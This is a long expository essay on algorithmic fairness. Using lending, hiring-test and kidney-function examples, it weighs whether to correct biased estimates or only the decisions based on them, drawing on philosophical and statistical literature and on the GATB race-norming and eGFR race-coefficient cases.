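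Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in models where a fact has a simple linear effect, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people whose records are otherwise alike, the fact goes with more of the recorded outcome but less of the true one, or the reverse. Deleting the neighbourhood therefore improves the estimates here, although deleting group membership made the trainees' estimates worse. The developer can calculate the fact's correlation with the recorded outcome from the data but usually has to guess its correlation with the true one. When they applied the idea to 25,918 real felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who would commit further crimes, and whether to include the neighbourhood depended on their assumptions.

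### Two assumptions about a gap

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, named two assumptions behind such choices. "What you see is what you get" means that the data reflect people roughly as they are. "We're all equal" means that the groups are alike underneath, so a gap between them in the data must come from measurement. Giving the groups equal scores corrects that measurement error under the second assumption, but introduces an error under the first.

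Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that "underneath" could mean two things. Groups might now have equal abilities that tests or CVs fail to show, a distortion the paper calls *measurement bias*. Or they might have had equal potential at birth but unequal chances to develop it, an influence the paper calls *life's bias*.

They illustrate the difference with an example from Reuben Binns, in which women have worse repayment records than men. If lenders let men pay late without recording it, women may be just as reliable, and the records are wrong. If women are more often single parents and so find it harder to repay, the records accurately reflect a difference that society helped to produce. Giving men and women equal scores removes a statistical bias in the first case and adds one in the second. The clinic and the bank discussed earlier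 used these two kinds of offset.

Both causes can contribute to the same gap. Suppose wrong marking accounts for 15 points of the 40-point gap between the trainees, and worse schooling for the other 25. Group B's true pass rate is then 35 percent. Raising its estimate from 20 to 35 percent makes the model more accurate, which is enough to justify the change. Raising it further, to 60 percent, makes the model less accurate, so the company would need a moral argument for the last 25 points.

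Hertweck and colleagues consider the argument that if it is unfair for people to lose out because of a measurement they don't control, it seems equally unfair for them to lose out because of a childhood they didn't control. This suggests a rule that a model should select groups at equal rates if and only if they had equal potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has separated them. Applying the rule requires deciding which influences are unjust, and people disagree about that. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading their children bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage.

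Hertweck and colleagues then argue that even this rule fails, in both directions. In their first counterexample, poverty caused by discrimination forces one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. A perfectly accurate test would lead doctors to treat that group more often. Equalizing treatment rates would mean either giving migraines to patients whose babies were never at risk or withholding treatment from patients whose babies need it. Nobody has reason to prefer equal rates here, even though the gap results from injustice.

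In the second counterexample, rescue drones save the most people by flying to a crowded city, where one group happens to live. The other group lives in the suburbs by preference, not because of any injustice, and its members are a tenth as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness still requires moving towards equal chances. This case is less robust than the first, as they admit. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible will reject their conclusion, and the case may show only that everyone deserves some chance of rescue, rather than an equal one.

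The first case is more persuasive, but it depends on the decision being good for some people and bad for others. A place in the care programme is good for nearly everyone who gets it. A developer therefore needs to know both what the decision does to people and where the gap came from before equalising anything.

### What the records cannot show

The company would see pass rates of 60 and 20 percent among the trainees if the examiners had wrongly failed 20 people in group B. It would see the same rates if they had marked every paper correctly, or if they had made some mistakes and schooling explained the rest of the gap. The company couldn't work out which of these happened by collecting more records of the same kind.

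*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) uses work visa decisions to illustrate the general problem. An applicant's religion might affect the decision, or country of origin might affect both religion and the decision. These two systems can produce identical data, so telling them apart requires further assumptions. Blum and Stangl's reweighing method relies on such an assumption. It estimates how many people in group B have the wrong label by comparing B's pass rate with A's, which works only if the true rates are equal. If the true rates differ, a developer using the method could correct for an error that never happened.

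Evidence from outside the records can distinguish between the possibilities. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests to compare with the bills. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two studies of policing that used an independent measure of behaviour. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did. Another team used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers were speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where speeding did not.

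Experiments can also help. Kusner and Loftus suggest sending health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. If the professionals' recommendations differ, the name must be the reason. If they don't, the test has ruled out only the name, and discrimination could still enter through factors that are harder to vary.

The outside measure may also be flawed. A patient's list of chronic conditions depends partly on seeing a doctor, and the Black patients in the hospital study made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for the white patients. If some of the Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed, the true disparity was larger than the recorded diagnoses show. Blood tests are less prone to this problem, but they also cover only the patients who were tested.

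The company could ask a second panel to mark the exam papers without knowing who wrote them. If the panel passes 30 people from group B, the original marking caused the gap, and a model that gives both groups 60 percent is correct. If it passes the same 10 people, the company will have good evidence that the gap in performance is real. It will still not know whether those who failed went to worse schools, or whether the exam tests what the job requires.

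## Should the estimate be changed, or only the decision?

Even if a bank's records are sound and its model is accurate, the bank may want to lend to more people from a disadvantaged group, group B. Suppose it lends to anyone with at least a 70 percent estimated chance of repaying, and an applicant from group B has an estimate of 62 percent. The bank could add 10 percentage points to every estimate for group B, raising this applicant's to 72. Or it could leave the estimates alone and lower group B's cut-off to 60. Either way, the bank approves everyone in group B whose original estimate was at least 60, so it makes the same loans.

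The two options differ in which estimate the rest of the bank sees. Suppose another department sets interest rates so that the bank breaks even, and the bank recovers $80 of every $100 it lends to someone who defaults. Ignoring other costs, the bank needs to charge 12.3 percent interest to people with a 62 percent chance of repaying and 7.8 percent to people with a 72 percent chance. A department that sees only the adjusted estimate of 72 percent will charge this applicant 7.8 percent, and the bank will lose about $2.80 on average for every $100 it lends at that rate to people whose chance of repaying is 62 percent.

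The applicant gains from that mistake, but the adjusted figure would also exclude them from free debt advice if the bank offered it to borrowers with estimates below 65. Accurate figures don't guarantee fair treatment either, since the applicant would then pay the higher interest rate. But the bank could decide openly whether to subsidise the interest, instead of doing so by accident.

### Accurate estimates, fair decisions

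In the economics paper *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator". It should change only how an organisation uses the predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. Applied to the bank, their reasoning is that once it has decided how many loans to make to group B, it should lend to the members most likely to repay, so it needs the most accurate ranking it can get. Adding 10 points to every group B score preserves the ranking within the group, but other corrections may not. For example, when the training company deleted group membership from its records, its model ranked northerners from group B above southerners who were just as likely to pass.

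Kleinberg and colleagues argue mainly against hiding race from an algorithm. Using data on college admissions, they show that including race can increase both equity and efficiency. To see how, suppose 100 people from group B apply for loans. Half have lived at one address for years but have irregular incomes, and 50 percent of them would repay. The other half move often but earn steady wages, and 70 percent of them would repay. In group A, which supplies most of the records, a long stay at one address predicts repayment better than steady wages do. A model without data on group membership will therefore rank group B's applicants in the wrong order. If the bank uses that ranking to make 50 loans to group B, 25 borrowers will default. With the right ranking, it could make 70 loans with the same number of defaults.

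The philosopher Fabian Beigang similarly separates *predictive fairness* from *allocative fairness*. Predictions aim at accuracy, so they are unfair if they are systematically wrong about a group, while decisions are unfair if they distribute goods such as loans unjustly. On this view, 62 percent can be a fair prediction even if a cut-off of 70 is an unfair way to allocate loans. Adding 10 points to the prediction would fix the allocation by introducing a systematic error.

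The distinction also helps with a disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier, so he requires each group's average score to match its base rate. The Encyclopedia replies that airports screen everyone's bags, even though some passengers are likelier than others to carry something forbidden, and that most people think this is fair. But an airport can screen all passengers without estimating that they are equally risky, so the example is a good objection to a rule about how to treat people but a weaker one to a rule about scores.

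### Where to set the cut-off

According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Robert Long argues that treating groups fairly means valuing the risks and costs of errors equally for each of them. If an error costs one group more, the decision-maker should reflect that in the group's threshold. A simple model of lending shows what this involves. A loan is worth making if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm:

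p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Here p is the chance of repayment, the benefit comes from a repaid loan, and the harm comes from a default. The cut-off for p is therefore harm / (harm + benefit), which is 70 percent if the harm is 7 and the benefit is 3. Suppose people in group B have nowhere else to borrow, so a repaid loan does them more good. If that raises the benefit from 3 to about 4.7, their cut-off falls to 60 percent.

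Long's principle doesn't always lead to a lower cut-off. People in group B may also have fewer savings, so a default would hurt them more. If the benefit and the harm were both 1.5 times as large for group B, its cut-off would stay at 70 percent. If only the harm were 1.5 times as large, the cut-off would rise to about 78 percent.

The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on what other lenders do. If they all use the same software, one mistake can prevent a person from borrowing anywhere. Creel and Hellman, whom the Encyclopedia also discusses, think arbitrary errors are not a moral concern in themselves but can become one when they exclude people on this scale.

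Separate cut-offs give some people grounds for complaint. An applicant from group A with a 65 percent chance of repaying is refused a loan, while an applicant from group B with a 62 percent chance gets one. Adding 10 points to group B's scores has the same effect but is harder to notice, because the bank can tell the applicant from group A that the other person had a higher score. A law that prohibits separate cut-offs would probably prohibit the extra points too.

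### Can a prediction itself be unfair?

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictions themselves can deserve moral criticism, not only the decisions based on them. They object to models that work less well for disadvantaged groups, and they argue that this objection can apply even if the bank corrects any unfairness at the cut-off.

Suppose the bank's model gives all 100 applicants from group B a 62 percent chance of repaying, when 50 of them have a 90 percent chance and the other 50 have a 34 percent chance. The average is correct, and the scores satisfy calibration within groups. If the bank lowers the cut-off to 60, it will lend to all 100, and 38 will default. No change to the cut-off can separate the two sets of applicants, because they all have the same score, but a more informative model would have identified the 50 who qualified under the ordinary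 cut-off of 70.

The Encyclopedia describes a related idea that Grant calls *evidentiary unfairness*. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have trouble showing that they differ from the rest of their group, even if the model makes no error about the group as a whole.

These arguments show that accurate estimates and fair decisions are not enough unless the estimates are also informative about every group. They don't support adding 10 points to an estimate that is already as good as the bank can reasonably make it. Lazar and Stone object to a model having too little information about disadvantaged people, and the remedy is better information.

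It is less clear that a prediction can be unjust regardless of its effects. Suppose the bank tests a model on old files, finds that it works badly for group B, and deletes the results before anyone uses them. It is hard to say who could complain. Lazar and Stone connect their theory to the idea of a *doxastic wrong*, which one person does to another simply by believing something about them. An example in *Morality Does Not Encroach* (Goodsell and Hawthorne 2024) casts doubt on some supposed cases. Sally, a union organiser, visits a club where, because of discrimination, nearly everyone of her ethnicity is on the staff. She assumes that Jim, who shares her ethnicity, works there, and introduces herself in the hope of recruiting him. Jim is in fact a member and an eminent scholar. Sally has made a mistake based on Jim's ethnicity, but it is far from obvious that she has wronged him. When such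 assumptions do wrong people, the wrong may lie mainly in the behaviour that follows.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns and harm some demographic groups more than others. Forecasts seem especially troubling if they rely on historical crime data shaped by injustice. The paper argues that neither predictive justice nor the prevailing statistical and causal theories can fully explain why the two algorithms seem morally different. If that is right, an estimate's origins may matter as well as its accuracy, which would be a reason to restrict its use but wouldn't make a higher estimate correct.

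### Leaving the correction to the loan officer

Danks and London suggest that whoever uses an algorithm's output can compensate for its bias. Here, the model would output 62 percent and a loan officer would approve the application anyway. The figure stays accurate, and the officer can consider facts that aren't in the file.

The drawback is that the result depends on the officer. If one officer mentally adds 5 points for group B and another adds 15, the applicant will get a loan only from the second. Discretion can also make a disparity worse. The Encyclopedia cites a study by Albright, which found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation based on risk scores and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors who could override the software corrected only a small part of the racial gap.

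Officers may also correct a score that the developers have already adjusted. The bank could prevent most of this with a written rule, but requiring every officer to approve people in group B with estimates above 60 would be the same as lowering the cut-off for that group.

### Can a morally skewed estimate be rational?

So far, we have treated the 72 percent estimate as a useful fiction at best. But some philosophers think moral considerations can affect what it is rational to believe. If they are right, a reasonable lender might sincerely estimate 72 percent where the records alone support 62.

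The debate started with Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all its attendants were Black. Gendler thinks the woman clearly made some kind of error, but doesn't think the error was ignoring base rates.

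Gendler concludes that, for people who reject racial inequality, living in a racially unequal society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable". They can either ignore accurate information about groups, which is irrational, or absorb it and then spend mental effort resisting the associations it creates.

The Cosmos Club case is weaker support for this than it seems, because the woman could have avoided the insult by using more of her evidence. The attendants all wore uniforms, and Franklin was wearing a suit. Suppose 95 percent of the Black men in the lobby were attendants, but only one attendant in a hundred was out of uniform. The odds that a Black man in a suit was an attendant would then be 19 to 1 multiplied by one hundredth, or a probability of about 16 percent.

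Puddifoot (2017) argues in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias* that automatic stereotyping often makes people worse at using evidence, even when the stereotype reflects a real difference between groups. In one experiment, 75 percent of participants who watched a film of a Black person shoving a white person judged the shove violent, compared with 17 percent when a white person shoved a Black person. In another, participants who thought a woman was a librarian were more likely to remember her glasses, while those who thought she was a waitress were more likely to remember her beer. A recruiter who reads anonymous applications may therefore judge candidates more accurately and more fairly.

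Puddifoot accepts that a stereotype can improve a guess about someone when there is no other information. The argument is also about human attention and memory. It gives the bank a good reason to hide group membership from the officers who read applications, but it doesn't apply to a formula that gives each recorded fact a fixed weight and still produces an estimate of 62 percent.

Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, thinks the problem is how readily stereotypes come to mind, not that people know about them. People need that knowledge to recognise discrimination, but they can train themselves not to think of it at the wrong moment. In a simulation where participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot, those who had formed the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!" showed less racial bias. An organisation can do something similar by keeping data on race for its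 auditors and withholding it from the people who assess individuals.

Madva also reinterprets one of Gendler's main pieces of evidence, an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Participants read about an insurance executive considering six towns. Each year, fire or burglary damaged 10 percent of houses in three of the towns and less than 1 percent in the other three. Participants who read only this tended to favour higher premiums in the riskier towns. Those who also learned that the riskier towns were 85 percent Black tended to want equal premiums, particularly if they were liberals. Gendler calls this "epistemic self-censorship". But nobody had told the participants to maximise profits, and the liberals were no more inclined than others to dispute the statistics. They objected to a policy that would harm already disadvantaged people. On this reading, they accepted the estimates and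 changed the decision, as a bank does when it lowers a cut-off.

### Letting moral costs into the estimate

Basu's *The Specter of Normative Conflict* reports another objection to the dilemma, from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. Saul argues that if opposing racism requires irrationality, this supports a political story in which anti-racists refuse to face facts. Her argument gives a reason to hope Gendler is wrong, but not evidence that she is. Basu's own answer is *moral encroachment*, the view that moral considerations can change what a person's evidence justifies them in believing.

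On many versions of this view, a person needs stronger evidence to believe a claim outright if a mistake would wrong someone. Basu discusses a similar idea in law. A bus hits a car at night in a town where 80 percent of the buses belong to the Blue Bus Company. A court won't hold the company liable on that figure alone, but it can still accept that there is an 80 percent chance the bus was the company's. A higher standard for belief can therefore leave the estimate unchanged. To justify the bank's 72 percent, moral considerations would have to affect *degrees* of belief.

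Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, argue that they can. Someone reads about a reliable survey of 500 women who work at universities, of whom 150 are faculty and 350 are administrative assistants. Later they meet Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. The obvious estimate of the chance that she is on the faculty is 30 percent. But in Bayesian statistics, an estimate combines the evidence with a *prior*, which is what the person believed beforehand. We can think of this prior as a number of imaginary women the person has already met:

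estimate = (imaginary faculty + 150) / (all imaginary women + 500)

With a weak prior centred on one half, the estimate for Mary is about 31 percent. A prior equivalent to 300 imaginary faculty members and 100 imaginary assistants raises it to 450/900, or 50 percent.

Babic and Johnson King think the choice of prior can depend partly on how morally bad each mistake would be. A weather forecaster may reasonably worry more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm, and someone may likewise think it worse to take a professor for an assistant than the reverse. A low estimate of the probability that a person is a professor will then seem riskier to them, so they will start above one half before seeing any evidence. Their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and they revise those beliefs correctly when they read the survey. Babic and Johnson King add that starting at one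 half isn't neutral either, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the strength of the prior, which the moral argument doesn't determine. In the example, the person's attitude to risk calls for a prior that averages 0.7. (The prior of 300 to 100 actually averages 0.75. An equally strong one that averaged 0.7 would give an estimate of 48 percent.) A prior of 7 imaginary faculty members and 3 assistants also averages 0.7, but it gives an estimate of 31 percent for Mary, the same as for someone who thinks the mistakes are equally bad. Concern for Mary might explain why a person starts with a high estimate, but not why they should be as confident as if they had already met 400 women.

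Babic and Johnson King accept that enough evidence should outweigh any permissible prior, and banks often have plenty. If 6,200 of 10,000 past borrowers from group B repaid, the bank would have to imagine another 10,000 borrowers, 82 percent of whom repaid, to raise its estimate from 62 to 72 percent. The argument is stronger for a small group. If the bank has records of only 10 past borrowers, 6 of whom repaid, adding 10 imaginary borrowers, 8 of whom repaid, raises the estimate from 60 to 70 percent, and ten records are too few to rule out either figure.

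There may also be moral risks in both directions. In *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* (2023), Babic and Johnson King imagine a customer in a sports shop who sees a young person of colour hanging up clothes. Assuming that this person works there may be a form of racial profiling, but reluctance to assume it may imply that there is something shameful about working in a shop. A lender has a similar problem, because underestimating someone's chance of repaying can deny them a loan they would have repaid, while overestimating it can leave them with a debt they can't repay.

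### Raising everyone's estimate at once

Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that moral encroachment on degrees of belief conflicts with basic rules of probability. In their main example, Victor visits a company and knows that exactly 10 of its 1,000 women are managers. He hears one of the women, Joan, in the corridor. If nothing else he knows suggests that she is a manager, his estimate should be about 1 percent. Suppose moral considerations raised it to 30 percent. Because there are exactly 10 managers, his probabilities for the 1,000 women must add up to 10, so those for the other 999 must fall to an average of about 0.97 percent. He would be favouring Joan over the other women only because he had heard her voice.

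Victor could give every woman a 10 percent chance of being a manager, but those estimates imply 100 managers among the 1,000 women, and he knows there are 10. In Goodsell and Hawthorne's example, he can take a guaranteed reward of 1 for each woman or a bet that pays slightly less than 100 if she is a manager. If he acted on his estimates, he would take all 1,000 bets and receive slightly less than 1,000 in total, when refusing them all would bring in exactly 1,000. A sensible person would therefore refuse at least some of the bets, and so act as if those women had about a 1 percent chance of being managers, whatever estimate that person stated.

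The bank's extra points create the same problem. If the bank expects 620 of 1,000 borrowers from group B to repay, it can't also believe that each has a 72 percent chance of repaying, since that would mean expecting 720 repayments.

Babic and Johnson King might reply that people rarely know such totals and usually have only a sample. Goodsell and Hawthorne therefore change the case. Victor doesn't know how many women are managers, but he picks 300 of the 1,000 women's names apparently at random and learns that none of the 300 is a manager. The chance of this would be about 3 percent if 10 of the women were managers, and about one in 100 million billion if 100 were. To remain optimistic, Victor would have to suspect that something had skewed his selection towards women who aren't managers. He would also underrate the evidence that the company discriminates against women, and underrating it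 is a separate moral failing.

This second case is more extreme than Mary's. Someone could give Mary a 50 percent chance without believing the survey was rigged, just by starting with strong opinions and no evidence for them. Goodsell and Hawthorne's argument is therefore most convincing when there is a lot of data. When there is little, moral concerns may influence a prior without contradicting anything the lender knows. That leaves some room for moral concerns to shape the estimate, but not for a 10-point bonus that stays the same however many records the bank collects.

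### When underestimates cost more

Statisticians have another way to let the harm from an error affect a number. Suppose the bank has few records for a small group and thinks its repayment rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 74 percent. The average of these possibilities is 62 percent. Suppose also that underestimating the rate does three times as much harm per point as overestimating it.

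Raising the reported figure slightly adds one unit of harm if the true rate is below it and saves three units if the true rate is above it. The bank should therefore keep raising the figure until the true rate is three times as likely to be below it as above it:

chance that the true rate is below the figure = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75 percent

The best figure to report is the 75th percentile, which is 68 here. Reporting 68 instead of 62 reduces the expected harm from 12 units to 9. Statisticians call this rule the solution under *asymmetric linear loss*. It works for rates and amounts, but it doesn't give a sensible probability for one borrower's yes-or-no outcome, because the 75th percentile for someone with a 62 percent chance of repaying is "repays".

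The bank can rationally report a figure of 68 even though it is higher than the bank's average expectation. Its beliefs still range evenly from 50 to 74 percent, and it has chosen what to report in view of the costs, much as it might choose a cut-off. If better records narrowed the range to between 61 and 63 percent, the best figure to report would be 62.5.

The right figure also depends on who will use it. Overestimates might cost the department that sets interest rates three times as much as underestimates, and it would then want the 25th percentile, which is 56. It can't work that out from the number 68 alone. The bank should therefore circulate the whole range and let each department choose the figure it needs.

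### What should the bank disclose?

An adjusted figure misleads people who take it for an ordinary estimate. The bank's file is wrong if it gives the applicant's "chance of repayment" as 72 percent when 10 of those points were added for membership of group B. Readers can tell what the number means if the file calls it a "lending score" and explains that it includes those 10 points.

Anyone who uses the score needs to know the size and direction of the adjustment, which people it applies to and what decision it is for. They also need the original estimate, or a way to recover it. If the bank added a constant 10 points, users can subtract them. If the developers built a fairness penalty into the training, there may be no unadjusted score to recover. The developers could then train a second model without the penalty, or publish the share of people in each group who repay at each score. A table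 showing that 62 percent of people in group B with a score of 72 repay would be enough to set an interest rate. This information has to accompany the score whenever another department or company receives it.

The borrower has a particularly strong claim to the accurate figure. A borrower who is told they have a 72 percent chance of repaying will think their risk of default is 28 percent, when it is really 38 percent. They may then borrow more than they should, which would harm the person the bank was trying to help. Applicants from group A also have a claim to know about the adjustment if it affects who gets a loan, since otherwise they can't challenge it.

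Disclosing an adjustment can weaken it, because loan officers who know about the extra 10 points might subtract them and refuse the applicant. A bank could prevent this by keeping the adjustment secret, but it would then depend on deceiving its own staff. A lower cut-off doesn't have this problem, because an officer can know that the applicant's chance of repaying is 62 percent and still be required by the bank's policy to approve the loan.

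## What has happened when institutions biased their estimates on purpose?

In the 1980s the United States Employment Service, a federal agency that supports state job centres, ran a scheme much like the bank's extra points. Few of the people it affected knew how it worked. The job centres referred applicants to employers, and the Service's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) helped predict how well applicants would do a job. Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Referring applicants in order of raw score would have sent employers very few Black candidates.

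### Ranking job seekers within racial groups

The Service instead ranked each applicant against others of the same group. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a National Research Council committee's 1989 review of the scheme, explains the conversion. A job centre first turned an applicant's results into five scores, one for each family of jobs. It then looked up each score in a table for Black, Hispanic or "other" workers and gave employers the resulting percentile. In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both placed at the 70th percentile. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) gives an example from another family, in which a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

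The statistical standard here is whether people with the same score perform equally well. The raw scores roughly met it, since Black and white workers with the same score did about equally well, and any error was slightly in Black workers' favour. The converted scores did not. An applicant in the middle of the white table and one in the middle of the Black table both received a score of 50, but the committee estimated that the white applicant had a 50 percent chance of being an above-average worker and the Black applicant a 40 percent chance. The gap was this small because the test was a weak predictor, with a correlation of about 0.3 between scores and supervisors' ratings.

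The Service told employers how the method worked, but not which group an applicant belonged to or how much it had adjusted the score. It didn't tell applicants that there were separate tables, which the committee called deceptive.

The Justice Department threatened to sue the Service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the Service would stop expanding the scheme until the committee had reported. The committee's reasoning anticipated the COMPAS dispute by a quarter of a century. It used a study of 136 employed carpenters and classified each by whether they were a good or poor worker and whether they would have passed or failed the test.

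| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers (base rate) | 78% | 36% |
| Share of those who passed who were good workers | 87% | 62% |
| Share of good workers who failed | 15% | 50% |
| Share of poor workers who passed | 45% | 17% |

White carpenters who passed were more likely to be good workers than Black carpenters who passed, so on that measure the test favoured Black carpenters. But good Black carpenters were more than three times as likely to fail as good white ones. The committee called the two ideas *predictive fairness* and *performance fairness*, and noted that an imperfect test can't satisfy both when the groups differ.

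The committee also worked out how large an adjustment performance fairness requires. Suppose that the minority group's average score is m standard deviations lower, and that the correlation between score and performance is r in both groups. If the test predicts equally well for everyone, the groups' average performance differs by only r × m. Now take a minority worker and a majority worker who perform equally well. The minority worker is further above their own group's average performance, by r × m, so we should expect their test score to be further above their group's average score, by r × r × m. That makes up r²m of the original gap, which leaves:

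gap in scores between equally good workers = (1 − r²)m

When r is 0.3, the gap between equally good workers is still 91 percent of the full gap. A perfect test would leave no gap between them, so no adjustment would be needed. The Service's method removed the whole gap, which was very close to what performance fairness called for with a test this weak.

The committee then estimated that if employers saw the top 20 percent of majority applicants by raw score, they would see about 4 percent of minority applicants. Ranking within groups would raise that to 20 percent and reduce the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. Under less favourable assumptions, in which the test somewhat overestimates Black workers' performance, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee thought such losses trivial if employers hire one applicant in three, but more serious if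 they hire one in ten or twenty.

It concluded that the Service should keep adjusting scores, because the failings of the test "should not fall more heavily on the social groups already burdened" by discrimination. It also recommended that the Service disclose the adjustment by giving employers and applicants both the percentile, with the group named, and an unadjusted estimate of the applicant's chance of being an above-average worker.

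The committee also found fault with the size of the adjustment. The Service had based its tables on convenient samples of workers across many jobs, but the groups often differ less among applicants for the same job. When the committee applied the tables to workers in 72 jobs, with a cut-off that accepted half of the majority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55 percent. That suggests a slight overcorrection, although applicants may differ from people already in the job.

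Gottfredson regarded the committee's argument as a political preference presented as science. Psychologists usually call a test biased if the same score predicts different performance for different groups. Only a test biased in favour of the lower-scoring group could pass the committee's standard, so the purpose of race-norming was "precisely to introduce such racial bias". The committee would have had trouble denying this, but it could have answered that predictive bias is not the only kind that matters.

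Her other objections are harder to answer. The committee stressed that the errors it worried about affect low scorers of every race, and 11 good white carpenters failed the test, compared with 8 good Black ones. But the remedy raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and of nobody else. Because job centres referred the highest scorers first, the adjustment mainly helped minority applicants who already had fairly high scores, not the able low scorers who were the reason for it.

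Gottfredson also recalculated the carpenter example with the adjustment. Fourteen of the 16 good Black carpenters would pass instead of 8, and 17 of the 29 poor ones would pass instead of 5. Among the Black carpenters who passed, 55 percent would be poor workers, up from 38 percent, compared with 13 percent among the white carpenters who passed. The sample is tiny and the cut-offs were arbitrary, but the example shows how much a strict version of performance fairness can reduce predictive fairness.

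Critics added that the committee had underestimated how well the test predicts performance. That matters more for how much job performance the adjustment sacrifices than for the size of the adjustment. Even if the correlation were 0.5, the average test scores of equally good workers from different groups would still differ by 75 percent of the original gap.

The committee had proposed, as a compromise, that job centres refer everyone who qualified by either ranking. In its example, an employer with two vacancies who asked for four candidates would get six. Nobody would lose a referral, but the white candidates would face more competition for the two jobs.

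Congress never had to consider that plan. Gottfredson reports that language based on the committee's idea of fairness had appeared in the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. The sponsors of the 1991 bill were already denying that it would lead to quotas, and when the language attracted public attention, they accepted a ban on adjusting scores. The Employment Service stopped converting scores by race. Most state agencies then stopped using the test for referrals, because the unadjusted version exposed them to lawsuits over its effect on minorities. The ban therefore ended the statistical bias, but most agencies did not switch to the more accurate raw scores.

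### Taking race out of a kidney equation

Doctors made the opposite kind of change when they removed race from an estimate of kidney function. They assess kidney disease by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. GFR is laborious to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail.

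An equation for estimating kidney function, published in 1999, gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. Its developers attributed the difference to Black people having more muscle on average. The equation that replaced it in 2009 multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, which raised a result of 18 to 20.9. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20, so the multiplier could make a Black patient start later.

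*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, a study of Black patients' access to transplants, calls the claim about muscle a misconception unsupported by evidence. The multiplier did come from evidence, since Black participants in the original research had higher measured filtration rates than others with the same creatinine. But that finding doesn't show what caused the difference, and because the samples were American, it may not hold for Black people elsewhere. According to *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*, international guidelines now say that equations should not use race, because it is a social category whose meaning varies by place and time.

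In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues published a new equation, refitted without race, and tested it on about 4,000 people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
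| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Dropping the multiplier without refitting the equation would have produced a large omitted-variable bias for Black patients. Refitting spread the error over both groups. For Black participants, the new equation underestimated kidney function by about as much as the old one had overestimated it, and for everyone else it was less accurate than before. The statistical standard here is measured GFR, and the moral norm is that race should not delay anyone's treatment. Underestimating kidney function tends to bring treatment forward, so the new error for Black patients serves that norm, at least in decisions about when to refer someone to a specialist.

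In 2023 the American transplant network required hospitals to look for Black patients whose waiting time would have started earlier without the multiplier. By March 2024, more than 14,000 had gained waiting time, about two years on average. This is probably the clearest benefit to identifiable people from any of these deliberate changes. It also moved other patients down the list, because the supply of kidneys did not grow. The full title of the single-centre study includes the words "A Policy Change Is Not Enough", and a better estimate can't by itself get a patient referred, tested and listed.

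Switching equations changes fewer diagnoses than the change in averages might suggest. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in a multi-ethnic population in the Netherlands. Participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had average estimates 3.2 and 4.6 points above those of other participants with the 2009 equation, but 10.4 and 8.9 points below with the new one. More of them therefore met the definition of chronic kidney disease, and fewer of the other participants did. Yet roughly 99 percent of participants had the same disease status under both equations, because most people are far from the cut-off. Comparing the equations can't determine which one is right.

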